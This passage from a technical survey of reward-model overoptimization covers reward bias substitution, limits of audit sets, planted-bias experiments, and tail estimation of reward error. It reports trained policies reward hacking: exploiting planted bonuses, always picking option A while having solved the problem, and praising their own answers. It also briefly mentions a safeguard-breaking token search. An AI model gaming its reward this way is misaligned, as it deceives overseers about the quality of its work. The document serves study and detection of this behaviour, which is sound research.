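Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that the policy stops gaining reward from one overrated feature and starts gaining it from another. Their proposed mechanism is plausible. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes up words, and earlier studies found that reward models score the same answer higher when it states more confidence.

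The loss of accuracy is well supported, but the mechanism is less certain. Between w = 0 and w = 8, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of which came from lower accuracy. The experiment did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence in the optimized policy's answers, and it did not count refusals.

The strongest penalty, w = 8, also in effect added a new bias toward brevity. It made answers 22 tokens shorter than the base policy's, whereas unpenalized training had made them only 12 tokens longer (generation stopped at 256). The setting closest to simply removing the bias is w = 4, which brought length back to about the base level. The 4-point loss of accuracy at that setting could be chance.

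*Reward Bias Substitution* also cites an experiment that comes closer to overoptimization, in which Miao and colleagues applied a similar penalty during PPO training of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The win rate still declined late in training, and the policies had begun to refuse harmless requests. Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through examples and did not compare these policies with unpenalized ones.

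### What an audit set cannot detect

Lamparth and colleagues classify a removal by comparing the policy optimized before it with the policy optimized after it. They record the changes in true reward and in every other spurious feature, meaning a feature that does not itself affect quality.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Contaminated success |
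| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The result can also depend on the data used to estimate the bias. In one of their simulations, the annotators' preference for length was nonlinear, so the estimated weight on length was 1.0 in a sample of average-length answers and −1.4 in a sample of short ones. Subtracting the bias estimated from the average-length answers lowered true reward by 0.10, while subtracting the one estimated from the short answers raised it by 0.14.

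Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, called an audit set, for example by counting how many pairs the model ranks correctly. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the testers know the true reward of every response in the set.

The proof gives each response a length l, a confidence c and a quality q, with

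V = q and U = l + c + q.

Removing the length bias leaves a reward of c + q, where c is confidence and q is quality. In the audit set, length, confidence and quality are independent and standard normal. They are also standard normal under the base policy, but length may correlate with confidence (r_lc) and with quality (r_lq). Under a KL penalty of weight λ, the optimal policy shifts each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by λ. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −r_lc/λ and average true reward by −r_lq/λ.

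With r_lc = 0, the removal succeeds if r_lq = −0.5 and overcorrects if r_lq = 0.5. With r_lc = 0.5, the removal is either a contaminated success or a harmful substitution, depending on the sign of r_lq. All four cases use the same audit set and reward model, so they have the same audit scores.

This result has two limitations. The definition counts any change in another feature as substitution, and in the paper's harmful case confidence falls. Setting r_lc to −0.5 makes confidence rise, as the name "substitution" suggests, and the proof still works. The theorem also needs an audit set that differs from the base policy's own output. If the two match, testers can estimate both changes by weighting each audited response by e^(U/λ), although the estimates become unreliable when the optimized policy favors responses that are rare in the sample.

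Measuring true reward and the other features on the optimized policy's own outputs solves the problem almost by definition. Lamparth and colleagues showed why this matters when they retested two published length corrections, using each of five reward models to select the best of 64 responses. One correction fits a smooth curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it. Across prompts, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. On grade-school math problems, the correction lowered the accuracy of one reward model's selections from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other correction removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations. On general instructions, it reduced the within-prompt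 correlation for all five models and slightly improved the selections of four.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough to establish a successful removal. Five showed true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the retest. Twelve showed it rising but did not track a stated set of other features on the policy's outputs. The other thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on the policy's true reward. This standard is demanding because a feature that nobody tracked could always have changed. A method that fails to meet it may still work.

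### Why a surviving decline does not point to noise

Suppose experimenters remove a length bias and true reward still turns down. It is tempting to conclude that random error must be responsible, but a second bias would produce the same result. Let q, l and c be independent and standard normal under the base policy, with

U = q + l + c and V = q − 0.1 l² − 0.1 c².

The reward model overrates length and confidence, and too much of either is harmful. If optimization shifts each feature by a, it uses 3a²/2 nats and changes the true reward by a − 0.2a². The gain in true reward peaks at 9.4 nats and falls to zero at 37.5 nats.

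In this noise-free example, removing l from the reward produces the same setup as the earlier length example, with c in place of l. The peak moves to 25 nats and doubles in height, but the decline remains until the experimenters also remove c.

Whether the second bias gets worse depends on how the experimenters limit optimization. At a fixed KL divergence, removing length increases the shift in confidence by 22%, because the policy spends the same divergence on fewer features. At a fixed penalty weight, the shift in confidence stays at 1/λ. In that case nothing has taken the place of length, and the confidence bias was simply there all along. Correlated features complicate this further. In 14,375 responses by eight models to people who were in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers endorsing the user's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a penalty on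 length could also favor flattery. (In their own training runs, susceptibility to pushback from users did not change significantly.)

If true reward still declines after the known bias is removed, and best-of-N takes it clearly below the base policy's average, that is evidence against independent noise as the cause. If true reward stays above that average, noise and a second bias both remain possible causes.

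### Planted biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a language model that grades answers against a rubric. Its ordinary grade served as V. A second judge checked whether the answer contained a chosen feature f and, if so, added a bonus b:

U = V + b · f, with f equal to 0 or 1.

The features were certain words, a particular format, a blessing, and the model's praise for its own answer. With b = 0.5, they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks using GRPO. In six of the eight combinations of feature and task, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and V leveled off or fell while U kept rising.

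These are the three successful cases from the instruction-following task. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, and a value below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers.

| Planted bias | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Later score on an instruction-following benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for its own answer | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
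| Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| None | | | 33.3 |

The untrained model scored 31.7, so each bias left the policy worse than it was before training. The bonus could add at most half a point to any answer, so the planted error cannot have a heavy tail. However, the ordinary grade comes from a language model with its own biases, so V is only a proxy for quality.

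The theory of the KL penalty accounts for the order in which the biases appeared. As optimization begins, the frequency of f grows in proportion to its covariance with the score:

Cov(f, U) = b · Var(f) + Cov(f, V).

The second term helps increase a feature that accompanies good answers. A rare feature has almost no variance, so even a large bonus has little effect at first. Wang and colleagues suspect that two of their biases were never exploited because they were rare. An experiment that plants a rare feature and shows no decline may have stopped too early.

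In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) went further and left quality out of the reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on a score made of citations, legal jargon and length, each capped at three standard deviations from its usual level. Accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The policy may have learned to avoid committing to an answer. It may also have run out of room, because the answer belonged at the end and generation stopped at 256 tokens, while the score rewarded length up to about 308 words. Sahoo and Shenk could not separate these two explanations. Experimenters who plant a length bias should therefore set the token limit well above any length that the reward encourages.

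### The correct answer was always A

A bias can be planted without mislabeling any examples. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned grade-school math problems into multiple-choice questions. They made two training sets from the same 1,266 questions and answers, always putting the correct answer at option A in one and shuffling the options in the other. They used GRPO to train ten models of up to 14 billion parameters on each set, then tested them on 135 new questions with shuffled options.

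Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right after training on shuffled options. When the answer was always at A in training, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about chance. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems.

Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose A. Qwen2.5-3B did this in 19% of responses according to a check of the final number in its reasoning, and in 66% according to a language-model judge. After training on shuffled options, the rates were 0% and 6%. Although the two estimates differ widely, both show that the model had not simply lost its ability to do the math.

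The reward was correct on every training question, so the error X was zero throughout training, and neither label noise nor a heavy tail can explain the result. The policy failed because choosing A earned the same reward as solving the problem on every training question. The case therefore also resembles distribution shift, although the prompts changed rather than the responses. A reward model trained on similarly lopsided comparisons could learn a position bias too, but the experiment did not use a reward model.

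Mishra and colleagues then continued training for 200 steps with shuffled answer options. Some models recovered, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of 50 general-knowledge questions. Correcting the reward does not necessarily correct a policy that has already exploited it, so removal experiments should restart from the base policy.

The experiment used only the most extreme bias. If the correct answer is at A for a fraction s of the questions, a policy that always chooses A scores s on average. A model that solves 82% of the problems would gain from always choosing A only if s exceeded 0.82, while one that solves 40% would gain at any s above 0.4. Varying s would show whether models adopt the shortcut near the point where it starts to raise their score.

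### A failure that grows while success rises

Bias can also do damage before true reward declines. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that judges from camera images whether a robot has completed its instruction. The initial policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of trials and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%.

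| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| The simulator's record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer, with the other drawers put back before scoring | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

An experimenter who tracked only success would have concluded that training against Robometer was going well. The reward model also looked accurate, since it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures were easy to recognize because the robot had achieved very little. The model scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time.

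Under a weakly optimized KL objective, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the policy's overall average. Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all trials, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. Training replaced those remaining failures with both higher-scoring outcomes, so wrong-drawer failures became more common even though they scored slightly lower than successes.

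Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that needs only trials from the initial policy. It gave the right prediction in all nine of their main studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one setup of a block-stacking task, it predicted that the robot would learn to stack the wrong cube, and the rate of this error rose from 20% to 69%.

Their repair also removes the bias unusually cleanly. After each trial they copied the simulator's state, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its original position, and scored the new images. This removed the credit for opening the wrong drawer, and wrong-drawer failures rose no more than they did with the simulator's own signal. Rendering the final scene again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

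The same kind of bias can reduce success if optimization is strong enough. In a restricted version of the drawer task, where the policy chose among 24 fixed noise sequences, GRPO concentrated on the highest-scoring ones. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and success fell in both runs. A heavy tail did not cause the drop, because Robometer's score is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

### A dose-response experiment

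Comparing one biased reward with one unbiased reward shows that the bias matters, but gives little information about how much of a decline it explains. A dose-response experiment would vary the strength of the bias and check whether the decline changes by the predicted amount. Wang and colleagues did part of this when they varied the size of their bonus as a robustness check, and Lamparth and colleagues recommend subtracting only a fraction of an estimated bias. If subtracting some fraction raises true reward, subtracting the full estimate went too far. If no fraction does, the feature probably carried real information about quality.

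The planting half could use a gold reward model as V. The experimenter would first estimate how V varies with the feature f, using responses that cover a wide range of f, and subtract that effect. The remaining score W takes no account of f, and the proxy reward is U = W + b · f, for several strengths b including zero. Suppose f is length, and the earlier example holds with an adjustable weight. Then W = q, and

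U = q + b · l and V = q − 0.1 l².

The true reward then peaks at a gain of 2.5/b², after 12.5(1 + b²)/b⁴ nats, and declines afterward. If b · l were added to V itself, the score would still penalize excess length, so length would level off and, at the strengths in the table, true reward would keep rising.

| Planted strength b | Largest gain in true reward | KL divergence at the peak |
|---|---|---|
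| 0.5 | 10 | 250 nats |
| 1 | 2.5 | 25 nats |
| 2 | 0.6 | 3.9 nats |

Real features will not follow these numbers exactly, but the peak should move earlier and lower as b grows. If it does not move across a wide range of strengths, something other than the planted bias is causing the decline. The experiment should also include a harmless feature, such as a fixed opening phrase, as a control. Planting it should waste some of the divergence without lowering true reward.

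The policy's outputs can also reveal how strongly an existing reward model already favors a feature. If f is either present or absent and has nothing to do with the rest of the score, the optimal policy under a KL penalty produces it with probability p, where

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) + (b₀ + b)/λ.

Here p₀ is the base policy's frequency, b₀ is the reward model's own bias and b is the planted one. If λ = 0.2 and b₀ = 0, planting b = 0.5 raises a feature's frequency from 5% to 39%, and planting b = 1 raises it to 89%. If the unmodified reward model already raises the frequency to 12.5%, then b₀ is about 0.2, and planting b = −0.2 should bring it back to 5%. PPO only approximates the optimal policy, so the experimenter should first confirm that the method recovers a b₀ that a colleague has planted in secret.

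For the removal half, the bias should enter through the labels, because that is how real reward models are likely to acquire it. The adjusted gold score, W + b · f, would decide the winner of each pair, and the proxy would learn the preference in the ordinary way. The experimenter would then try to remove it at three stages, each in a separate run that starts from the base policy:

- **Labels.** Balance f between winners and losers, or add comparisons in which the loser contains it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does the latter by keeping the winning response and rewriting the losing one to include the feature without changing its substance. This improved three reward models on two tests of bias and mostly preserved their general accuracy, but those tests use fixed responses and cannot show what a policy would do.
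- **Reward model.** Remove the direction associated with f from the model's activations, or train a separate output for it as ODIN does.
- **Reward.** Subtract b · f from the finished score.

Relabeling every pair by W alone and retraining gives the reference curve. If subtracting b · f gives a curve below the reference, the network has probably learned a correlate of the feature, such as paragraph count instead of length. Removing the bias also changes the spread of the scores, which acts like changing the penalty weight, so the curves should be compared at equal KL divergence.

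At each checkpoint, the experimenter would measure length, stated confidence, agreement with the user, formatting and refusals in the policy's outputs. A rise in confidence doesn't prove that the reward model favors confidence. To test that, the experimenter can edit a response so that only one feature changes and score both versions, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does with features such as redundant phrases. The edited responses should come from the optimized policy, because a reward model may respond to confidence differently in those responses than in its training data.

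| Result after removing the planted bias | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The curve matches the reference | The planted bias caused the extra decline |
| The decline remains and another feature grows, and editing shows that the reward model pays for it | A second bias is at work |
| The decline remains, no tracked feature grows, and best-of-N takes true reward below the base average | The errors depend on quality, through an untracked bias, distribution shift or noise that is larger for bad answers |
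| The decline remains, no tracked feature grows, and true reward stays above the base average | Independent heavy-tailed noise is possible, and so is an untracked bias |

Running enough seeds will take up much of the budget. With four runs at w = 8, Lamparth and colleagues got a 95% interval for trivia accuracy of 29% to 52%. Fitting one trend across five strengths uses every run, so it should detect a moderate effect with fewer seeds per setting than separate comparisons.

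## Measuring the tails of the score and of its error

If true reward still declines after experimenters remove a known bias, heavy-tailed noise is one of the remaining explanations. It should be detectable, because a few errors would be far larger than the rest. The statistical tools for finding such errors are old but easy to misuse on reward models. Most published measurements also describe the score U, while the heavy-tail explanation concerns the error X.

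### Four tools for examining a tail

A quantile plot pairs each value in a sorted sample with the value that a reference distribution would have at the same rank. If the sample and the reference distribution have the same shape, the points lie on a straight line. If the sample has a heavier upper tail, the points curve upward at the right end. The largest of 30,000 values should be about 4 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution, 7 for a Laplace distribution and 19 for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

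A log-survival plot shows the logarithm of P(X > x) against x. Exponential tails give a straight line, normal tails bend downward, and heavy tails flatten out. For a standard normal distribution, the top 0.1% starts 0.76 units above the start of the top 1%, and the top 0.01% starts another 0.63 units above that. For a Laplace distribution with scale 1, both gaps are 2.3 units. For the t-distribution, they are 5.7 and 12.0 units. The slope far out in the tail is −κ, where κ is the constant that determines whether the true reward keeps rising, levels off or returns to the base average.

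The Hill estimator reduces the tail to one number. It assumes a power law, P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−1/ξ), and estimates the tail index ξ. A t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/ν, while normal and exponential tails have ξ = 0. Under a power law, log(X/u) for values above a high threshold u is exponentially distributed with mean ξ, so the estimator averages these logarithms. For a sample sorted from the largest value x₁ downward, the estimate from the top k values is

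(1/k) · [log(x₁/x₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + log(xₖ/x₍ₖ₊₁₎)],

with a standard error of about ξ/√k.

With 30,000 draws from the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the estimate from the top 300 values averages 0.36, with a standard error of 0.02. This is above the true value of 0.33 because the distribution is not yet an exact power law at the top 1%. Using the top 1,500 values halves the standard error but raises the average to 0.41. Using only the top 30 lowers the average to 0.34 but triples the standard error to 0.06. Researchers therefore plot the estimate against k, the number of top values used, and look for a flat stretch.

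The Hill estimator uses ratios, so its result depends on where zero lies. This is a problem for reward models because preference comparisons leave the zero point arbitrary. The table shows the average estimate from the top 1% of a large sample.

| Distribution | True ξ | Hill estimate | Hill estimate after adding 3 to every value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
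| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

A Laplace sample (0.21) can therefore look heavier than a shifted t sample (0.15), although only the second has a heavy tail.

The generalized Pareto fit avoids this problem because it uses only the amounts y by which values exceed the threshold. It models them as

P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

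where σ sets the scale. As ξ approaches zero this becomes an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means that the distribution has an upper limit. The fit pays for its flexibility with a larger standard error, (1 + ξ)/√k. With 300 values and ξ = 0.33 that is 0.08, four times the Hill estimator's. Such a sample can distinguish three degrees of freedom from a light tail but not reliably from five.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows how easily such fits can mislead. The tests used toxicity scores of language-model outputs rather than reward-model scores, but the same problems can arise with any learned score. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a small model's inputs appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. Each fit used only 100 values, so the difference was barely larger than its standard error. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.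 A goodness-of-fit test had accepted every fit in the pilot, so passing such a test does not show that an estimate of ξ is reliable.

The scale of the score affected the estimate even more. When Zhou fitted the toxicity classifier's probabilities, ξ was between 0.9 and 1.2 for four language models. On the log-odds scale, and with a higher threshold, it was between −0.18 and 0. Zhou attributes the false heavy tails to the upper limit of 1 on probabilities. The conversion from log-odds probably also contributed, because a small probability is close to the exponential of its log-odds, and exponentiating an exponential tail produces a power law. The responses and their ranking were the same on both scales, so a tail index depends as much on the chosen scale as on the scorer.

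### The scores of two open reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models: Starling 7B-alpha, from 2023, and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The smaller model's scores looked normally distributed. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the exponential quantile plot, which contained an outlier, was consistent with either a light or a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 for higher values on the plot and fluctuated for lower ones.

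The Hill estimate of 0.20 is compatible with both a heavy tail and a light one. It matches the index of a heavy-tailed t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, but a light-tailed Laplace distribution gives nearly the same estimate at the top 1%. Either estimate would also change if the zero point of the scores were moved. Scores on random tokens are also a poor guide to what happens in RLHF, where the base policy writes mostly sensible text.

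The second sample is more relevant. Llama 2 7B-chat wrote 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens, each continuing from five random tokens, and Starling scored them. The scores were roughly normal with a longer lower tail, the exponential quantile plot bent downward, and the Hill estimate never settled, all of which is expected of a light tail. However, 16,000 draws can miss very rare responses. A type of response that never appears among them could still occur as often as about once in 5,300 responses, at 95% confidence.

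To look further out, Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that breaks a chatbot's safeguards. It repeatedly replaces tokens, using the gradient of the score to choose promising substitutes. After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence scored 2.24, while Llama's responses averaged −0.33. But Llama would write that sequence with a log-probability of only −1,339.7. If a policy produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, the KL divergence would be about

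0.01 · (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats,

and the average score would rise by only 0.01 · (2.24 + 0.33) = 0.026. If Llama's scores are normal, the same divergence spent on ordinary selection could raise the average by up to 5.2 standard deviations.

The search therefore did not find a cheap exploit of the kind behind catastrophic Goodhart. This is weaker evidence that no such exploit exists. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and it maximized the score without regard to probability, whereas a policy under a KL penalty needs both. A response only one point above average, but with a log-probability of −20, would yield over 30 times as much reward per nat as the sequence they found. A better search would maximize

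U(y) + λ · log π₀(y),

which would favor high-scoring text that the base policy might plausibly write.

The measurements support only the claim that Starling's scores on Llama 2's responses show no heavy tail among responses common enough to appear in a sample of 16,000. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution or check whether its parameters were stable across thresholds. Doing both on the same scores would improve the analysis and take little extra work.

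### From a light-tailed score to a light-tailed error

A simple argument supports the step that Kwa and colleagues take from a light-tailed score to a light-tailed error. Since X = U − V, an error above x requires either a score above x/2 or a true reward below −x/2, so

P(X > x) ≤ P(U > x/2) + P(V < −x/2).

If U has a light upper tail, X can have a heavy one only if V has a heavy lower tail. This is plausible, because some answers might be disastrously bad, such as those that recommend a lethal dose of a drug, and still get an ordinary score. But optimization does not favor these answers over others with the same score, so they would not by themselves explain why true reward falls as the score rises.

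A more serious problem is that the distribution of U contains no information about which responses get the high scores. A normal score could be a perfect measure of quality or have nothing to do with it. Starling itself is an example. Gui and colleagues tested the same version of it on Python programming problems, where choosing the best of 32 responses gave 16.5 percentage points fewer correct programs than choosing at random. Independent errors cannot do that, whatever their tail. (Starling ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly on this task, so there was no initial improvement either.)

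The same authors also tried to use the spread of the top scores to predict where a smaller N would help, across 13 reward models and five tasks. The cases where a smaller N helped had the wider spread only 36% of the time (95% interval 13% to 59%), so the test did not show that the tail of the score helps predict harm.

The choice of responses also affects what these measurements show. Samples from the base policy suit tests of the theorems of Kwa and colleagues, which concern the tail under that policy. But they may not resemble what a policy writes after long optimization. Sampling 16,000 responses mostly misses anything with a log-probability far below −10, whereas the policies of Wolf and colleagues moved hundreds of nats from the base policy. Under the distribution-shift explanation, the reward model's errors grow that far from the base policy.

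Finally, U and V have no common scale. The proxy reward includes an arbitrary constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Preference comparisons also give little information about the size of large reward differences, so the shape of the far tail depends heavily on how the network extrapolates. A mismatch of scale can make U − V nonzero even when the proxy ranks every pair correctly. For example, if U = 2V, then U − V equals V and has the same tail.

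### A tail estimate for each prompt

More recent work has put tail estimates to practical use. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate a tail for each prompt and use it to decide how aggressively to select responses. They rescale the proxy reward to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that, near the top,

P(1 − U ≤ g) ≈ g^(1/c),

where g is the gap to the maximum and c is an index for the prompt (they write κ). They estimate c by applying the Hill formula to 1/(1 − U), using the top √N of N responses.

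They use "heavy-tailed" to describe a large c, which means that many responses score close to the maximum of 1. A score with a maximum cannot have a heavy tail in the usual sense. If the formula held over the whole range, 0.1% of responses would score above 0.5 at c = 0.1, 50% at c = 1 and 93% at c = 10.

The method then draws one of the N responses with probability proportional to

[1 + (α − 1) · U/λ]^(1/(α − 1)), with α = 1 + c/(c + c₀),

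where c₀ is a constant, usually the median of c across prompts. For small c, α is near 1 and the weights are close to e^(U/λ), which strongly favors high scores. For large c, α approaches 2 and the weights grow only linearly with the score.

Hsu and colleagues tested the method with four reward models on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, using up to 1,024 responses per prompt. With ordinary best-of-N, true reward often fell at large N, and fixed linear weights stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally did at least as well as the better of the two. On the general instructions, c varied widely between prompts, so a tail measured on one set of prompts may not apply to another.

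The estimate of c uses only the proxy scores of responses from the base policy, so it cannot distinguish a prompt with many excellent answers from one with many overrated answers. The theory behind the method includes the size of the proxy's error, but as an average over all responses, which does not show whether the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses.

The estimate is also noisy and sensitive to the assumed maximum. Its standard error is about c/√K, where K is the number of top scores used. This error is 18% of c with 1,024 responses and 35% with 64. If scores are uniform up to 1 but the experimenter assumes a maximum of 1.05, the estimate from the top 3% falls from 1 to about 0.2. One could test whether the tail estimates cause the method's gains by assigning them to prompts at random and seeing whether performance drops.

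### Separate tails for right and wrong answers

Experimenters can avoid much of the scale problem by using tasks with checkable answers. All wrong answers to a question have the same true reward, so any differences between their scores are error. Gui and colleagues therefore recommend a log-survival plot of the wrong answers' scores, whose slope far out in the tail gives κ directly. They did not make this plot for their public data, which has only 32 responses per prompt, or one or two in the top 5%.

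The tail of wrong answers is not enough if right answers have errors of a different size. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normal scores, with a higher mean m₁ for right answers and a larger standard deviation s₀ for wrong ones. The two maxima are then about equal at

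N ≈ exp[(m₁ − m₀)² / (2(s₀ − s₁)²)],

and beyond that, wrong answers increasingly win. With a difference in means of 1 and s₁ = 1, this happens at about 7 draws if s₀ = 1.5, at 260 if s₀ = 1.3 and at 270,000 if s₀ = 1.2. (The formula gives a rough scale and not the exact peak in accuracy.) The tail index is zero in all these cases, so a study that reported only ξ would miss the difference between a reward model that fails almost at once and one that works up to any practical N.

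Yano and colleagues also propose estimating the four parameters without knowing which answers are right. They fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and assume that the group with the higher mean contains the correct answers. This is convenient for deciding when to stop sampling, but it cannot test the reward model. If the model systematically gives high scores to a certain kind of wrong answer, the method will count those answers as correct.

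### Measuring the error at each checkpoint

A direct measurement would follow X itself while the policy changes. The experimenter would use a gold reward model as V and save the policy at, for example, 0, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 nats from the base policy. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample fresh responses to the same prompts at every checkpoint, and score them with both the proxy and the gold model.
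2. For each prompt, subtract the base policy's average score from both sets of scores. This removes the arbitrary constants.
3. On held-out responses from the base policy, regress U on V to get an intercept a and a slope b. Define the error as X = (U − a)/b − V, and keep a and b fixed at all checkpoints.
4. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest values of X at several thresholds.
5. Separately, regress X on known features and on distance from the reward model's training data, then repeat the tail fit on what is left over.

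The direction of the regression in step 3 matters. Regressing V on U would predict V well, but the error would be correlated with V even if the noise were independent. If U and V have a correlation of 0.8, this error would have a correlation of −0.6 with V, and bad responses would seem overrated only because of the calibration. The experimenter should also repeat the tail fit with a curved calibration, since Zhou's results show how much the scale can change ξ.

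Pooling prompts can also mislead. If each prompt has normal errors but their spread differs between prompts, the pooled errors can have a heavy tail. Student's t-distribution, for example, is a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. Best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant tail is the one within prompts. The experimenter can divide X by its spread for each prompt under the base policy, but must estimate that spread from many responses. Dividing normal errors by a standard deviation estimated from eight other responses produces a t-distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which creates a false heavy tail. With 100 responses this effect is negligible.

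Step 4 determines the sample size. Using the standard error of the generalized Pareto fit, an experiment has an 80% chance of distinguishing ξ from zero at the usual 5% level if the number of values above the threshold is about

(1.96 + 0.84(1 + ξ))² / ξ².

The last row of the table uses Zhou's formula for comparing two conditions.

| Effect to detect | Values above the threshold | Responses if the threshold is the top 1% |
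|---|---|---|
| ξ = 0.33 (3 degrees of freedom) | 85 | 8,500 |
| ξ = 0.20 (5 degrees of freedom) | 220 | 22,000 |
| ξ = 0.17 (6 degrees of freedom) | 310 | 31,000 |
| ξ = 0.10 (10 degrees of freedom) | 830 | 83,000 |
| A change of 0.10 between two checkpoints, starting near zero | 1,570 each | 157,000 each |

An index of 0.17 is a sensible target, because in Gui and colleagues' main simulations only errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom made true reward decline within 512 draws. Meeting that target takes about 310 prompts with 100 responses each at every checkpoint. Setting the threshold at the top 5% would require only a fifth as many responses, but the estimate for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom would then be roughly 0.25 instead of the true 0.33. These sample sizes are minimums because they assume independent responses, and an optimized policy that keeps repeating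 itself will need more. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts.

Hsu and colleagues generated 12,600 responses per prompt for their general-instruction experiment, where a separate reward model served as the true reward. That is enough to measure the tail of the error under the base policy, even for individual prompts.

The regression in step 5 could take the form

X = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + γD + r,

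where the f's are features such as length, squared length and stated confidence, r is the remainder, and D is the distance from a response to the most similar responses in the training data. The regression needs less data than the tail fit. About 3,100 independent responses are enough to detect a correlation of 0.05. The harder problem is that features and distance tend to grow together during training. If the policy's answers get longer, they also get further from the training data. The experimenter should fit the two groups of variables both separately and together, and add responses that break the link, such as long answers in a familiar style and short ones in an unfamiliar style.

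Comparing the mean and median of X is a useful check that requires no tail fitting. Whenever the calibrated proxy reward rises and true reward falls, the mean of X must rise. In catastrophic Goodhart, a rare exploit causes the whole increase, and the median does not change. In the earlier example of a length bias, where X = l + 0.1 l², both the mean and the median rise by 7.5 by the time true reward peaks. This check is for trained policies, not best-of-N, where selection raises the error of the typical kept response even when the noise is independent.

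| Pattern | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| ξ is clearly positive under the base policy and stays positive in the remainder r | Heavy-tailed noise, or an untracked feature with a heavy tail |
| ξ is positive for X but near zero for r | A tracked feature or distance produces the heavy tail |
| ξ is near zero, and X rises with a feature at the same rate at every checkpoint | A bias tied to that feature |
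| ξ is near zero under the base policy, and X grows with distance even among responses with similar features | Distribution shift |
| ξ is near zero, but X varies more among bad responses | Light-tailed noise that depends on quality |
| The mean of X rises, but neither the features nor distance account for it | An untracked bias, or a poor measure of distance |

These interpretations rest on correlations, so the experimenter should test them by changing the suspected cause, for instance by balancing the feature or adding comparisons from the current policy. The gold model can also be wrong, because at 100 or 300 nats it too is scoring unfamiliar responses. A large X may therefore mean that the gold model has underrated a good answer. Having people judge a few hundred of the responses with the largest errors would show how often that happens.

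## Checking true quality among the highest-scored responses

Measuring the error directly requires putting the proxy reward and the true reward on a common scale. A simpler test needs no common scale, because best-of-N uses only the order of the proxy scores. For each prompt, experimenters sort a fixed pool of responses by proxy reward, then average the true reward at each rank across prompts. If this average declines toward the top of the ranking, the reward model gives higher scores to worse responses in the range from which best-of-N selects.

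### From the ranking to the best-of-N curve

As explained earlier, the average true reward under best-of-N depends only on Q(u), the average true reward of base-policy responses at quantile u of the proxy reward:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

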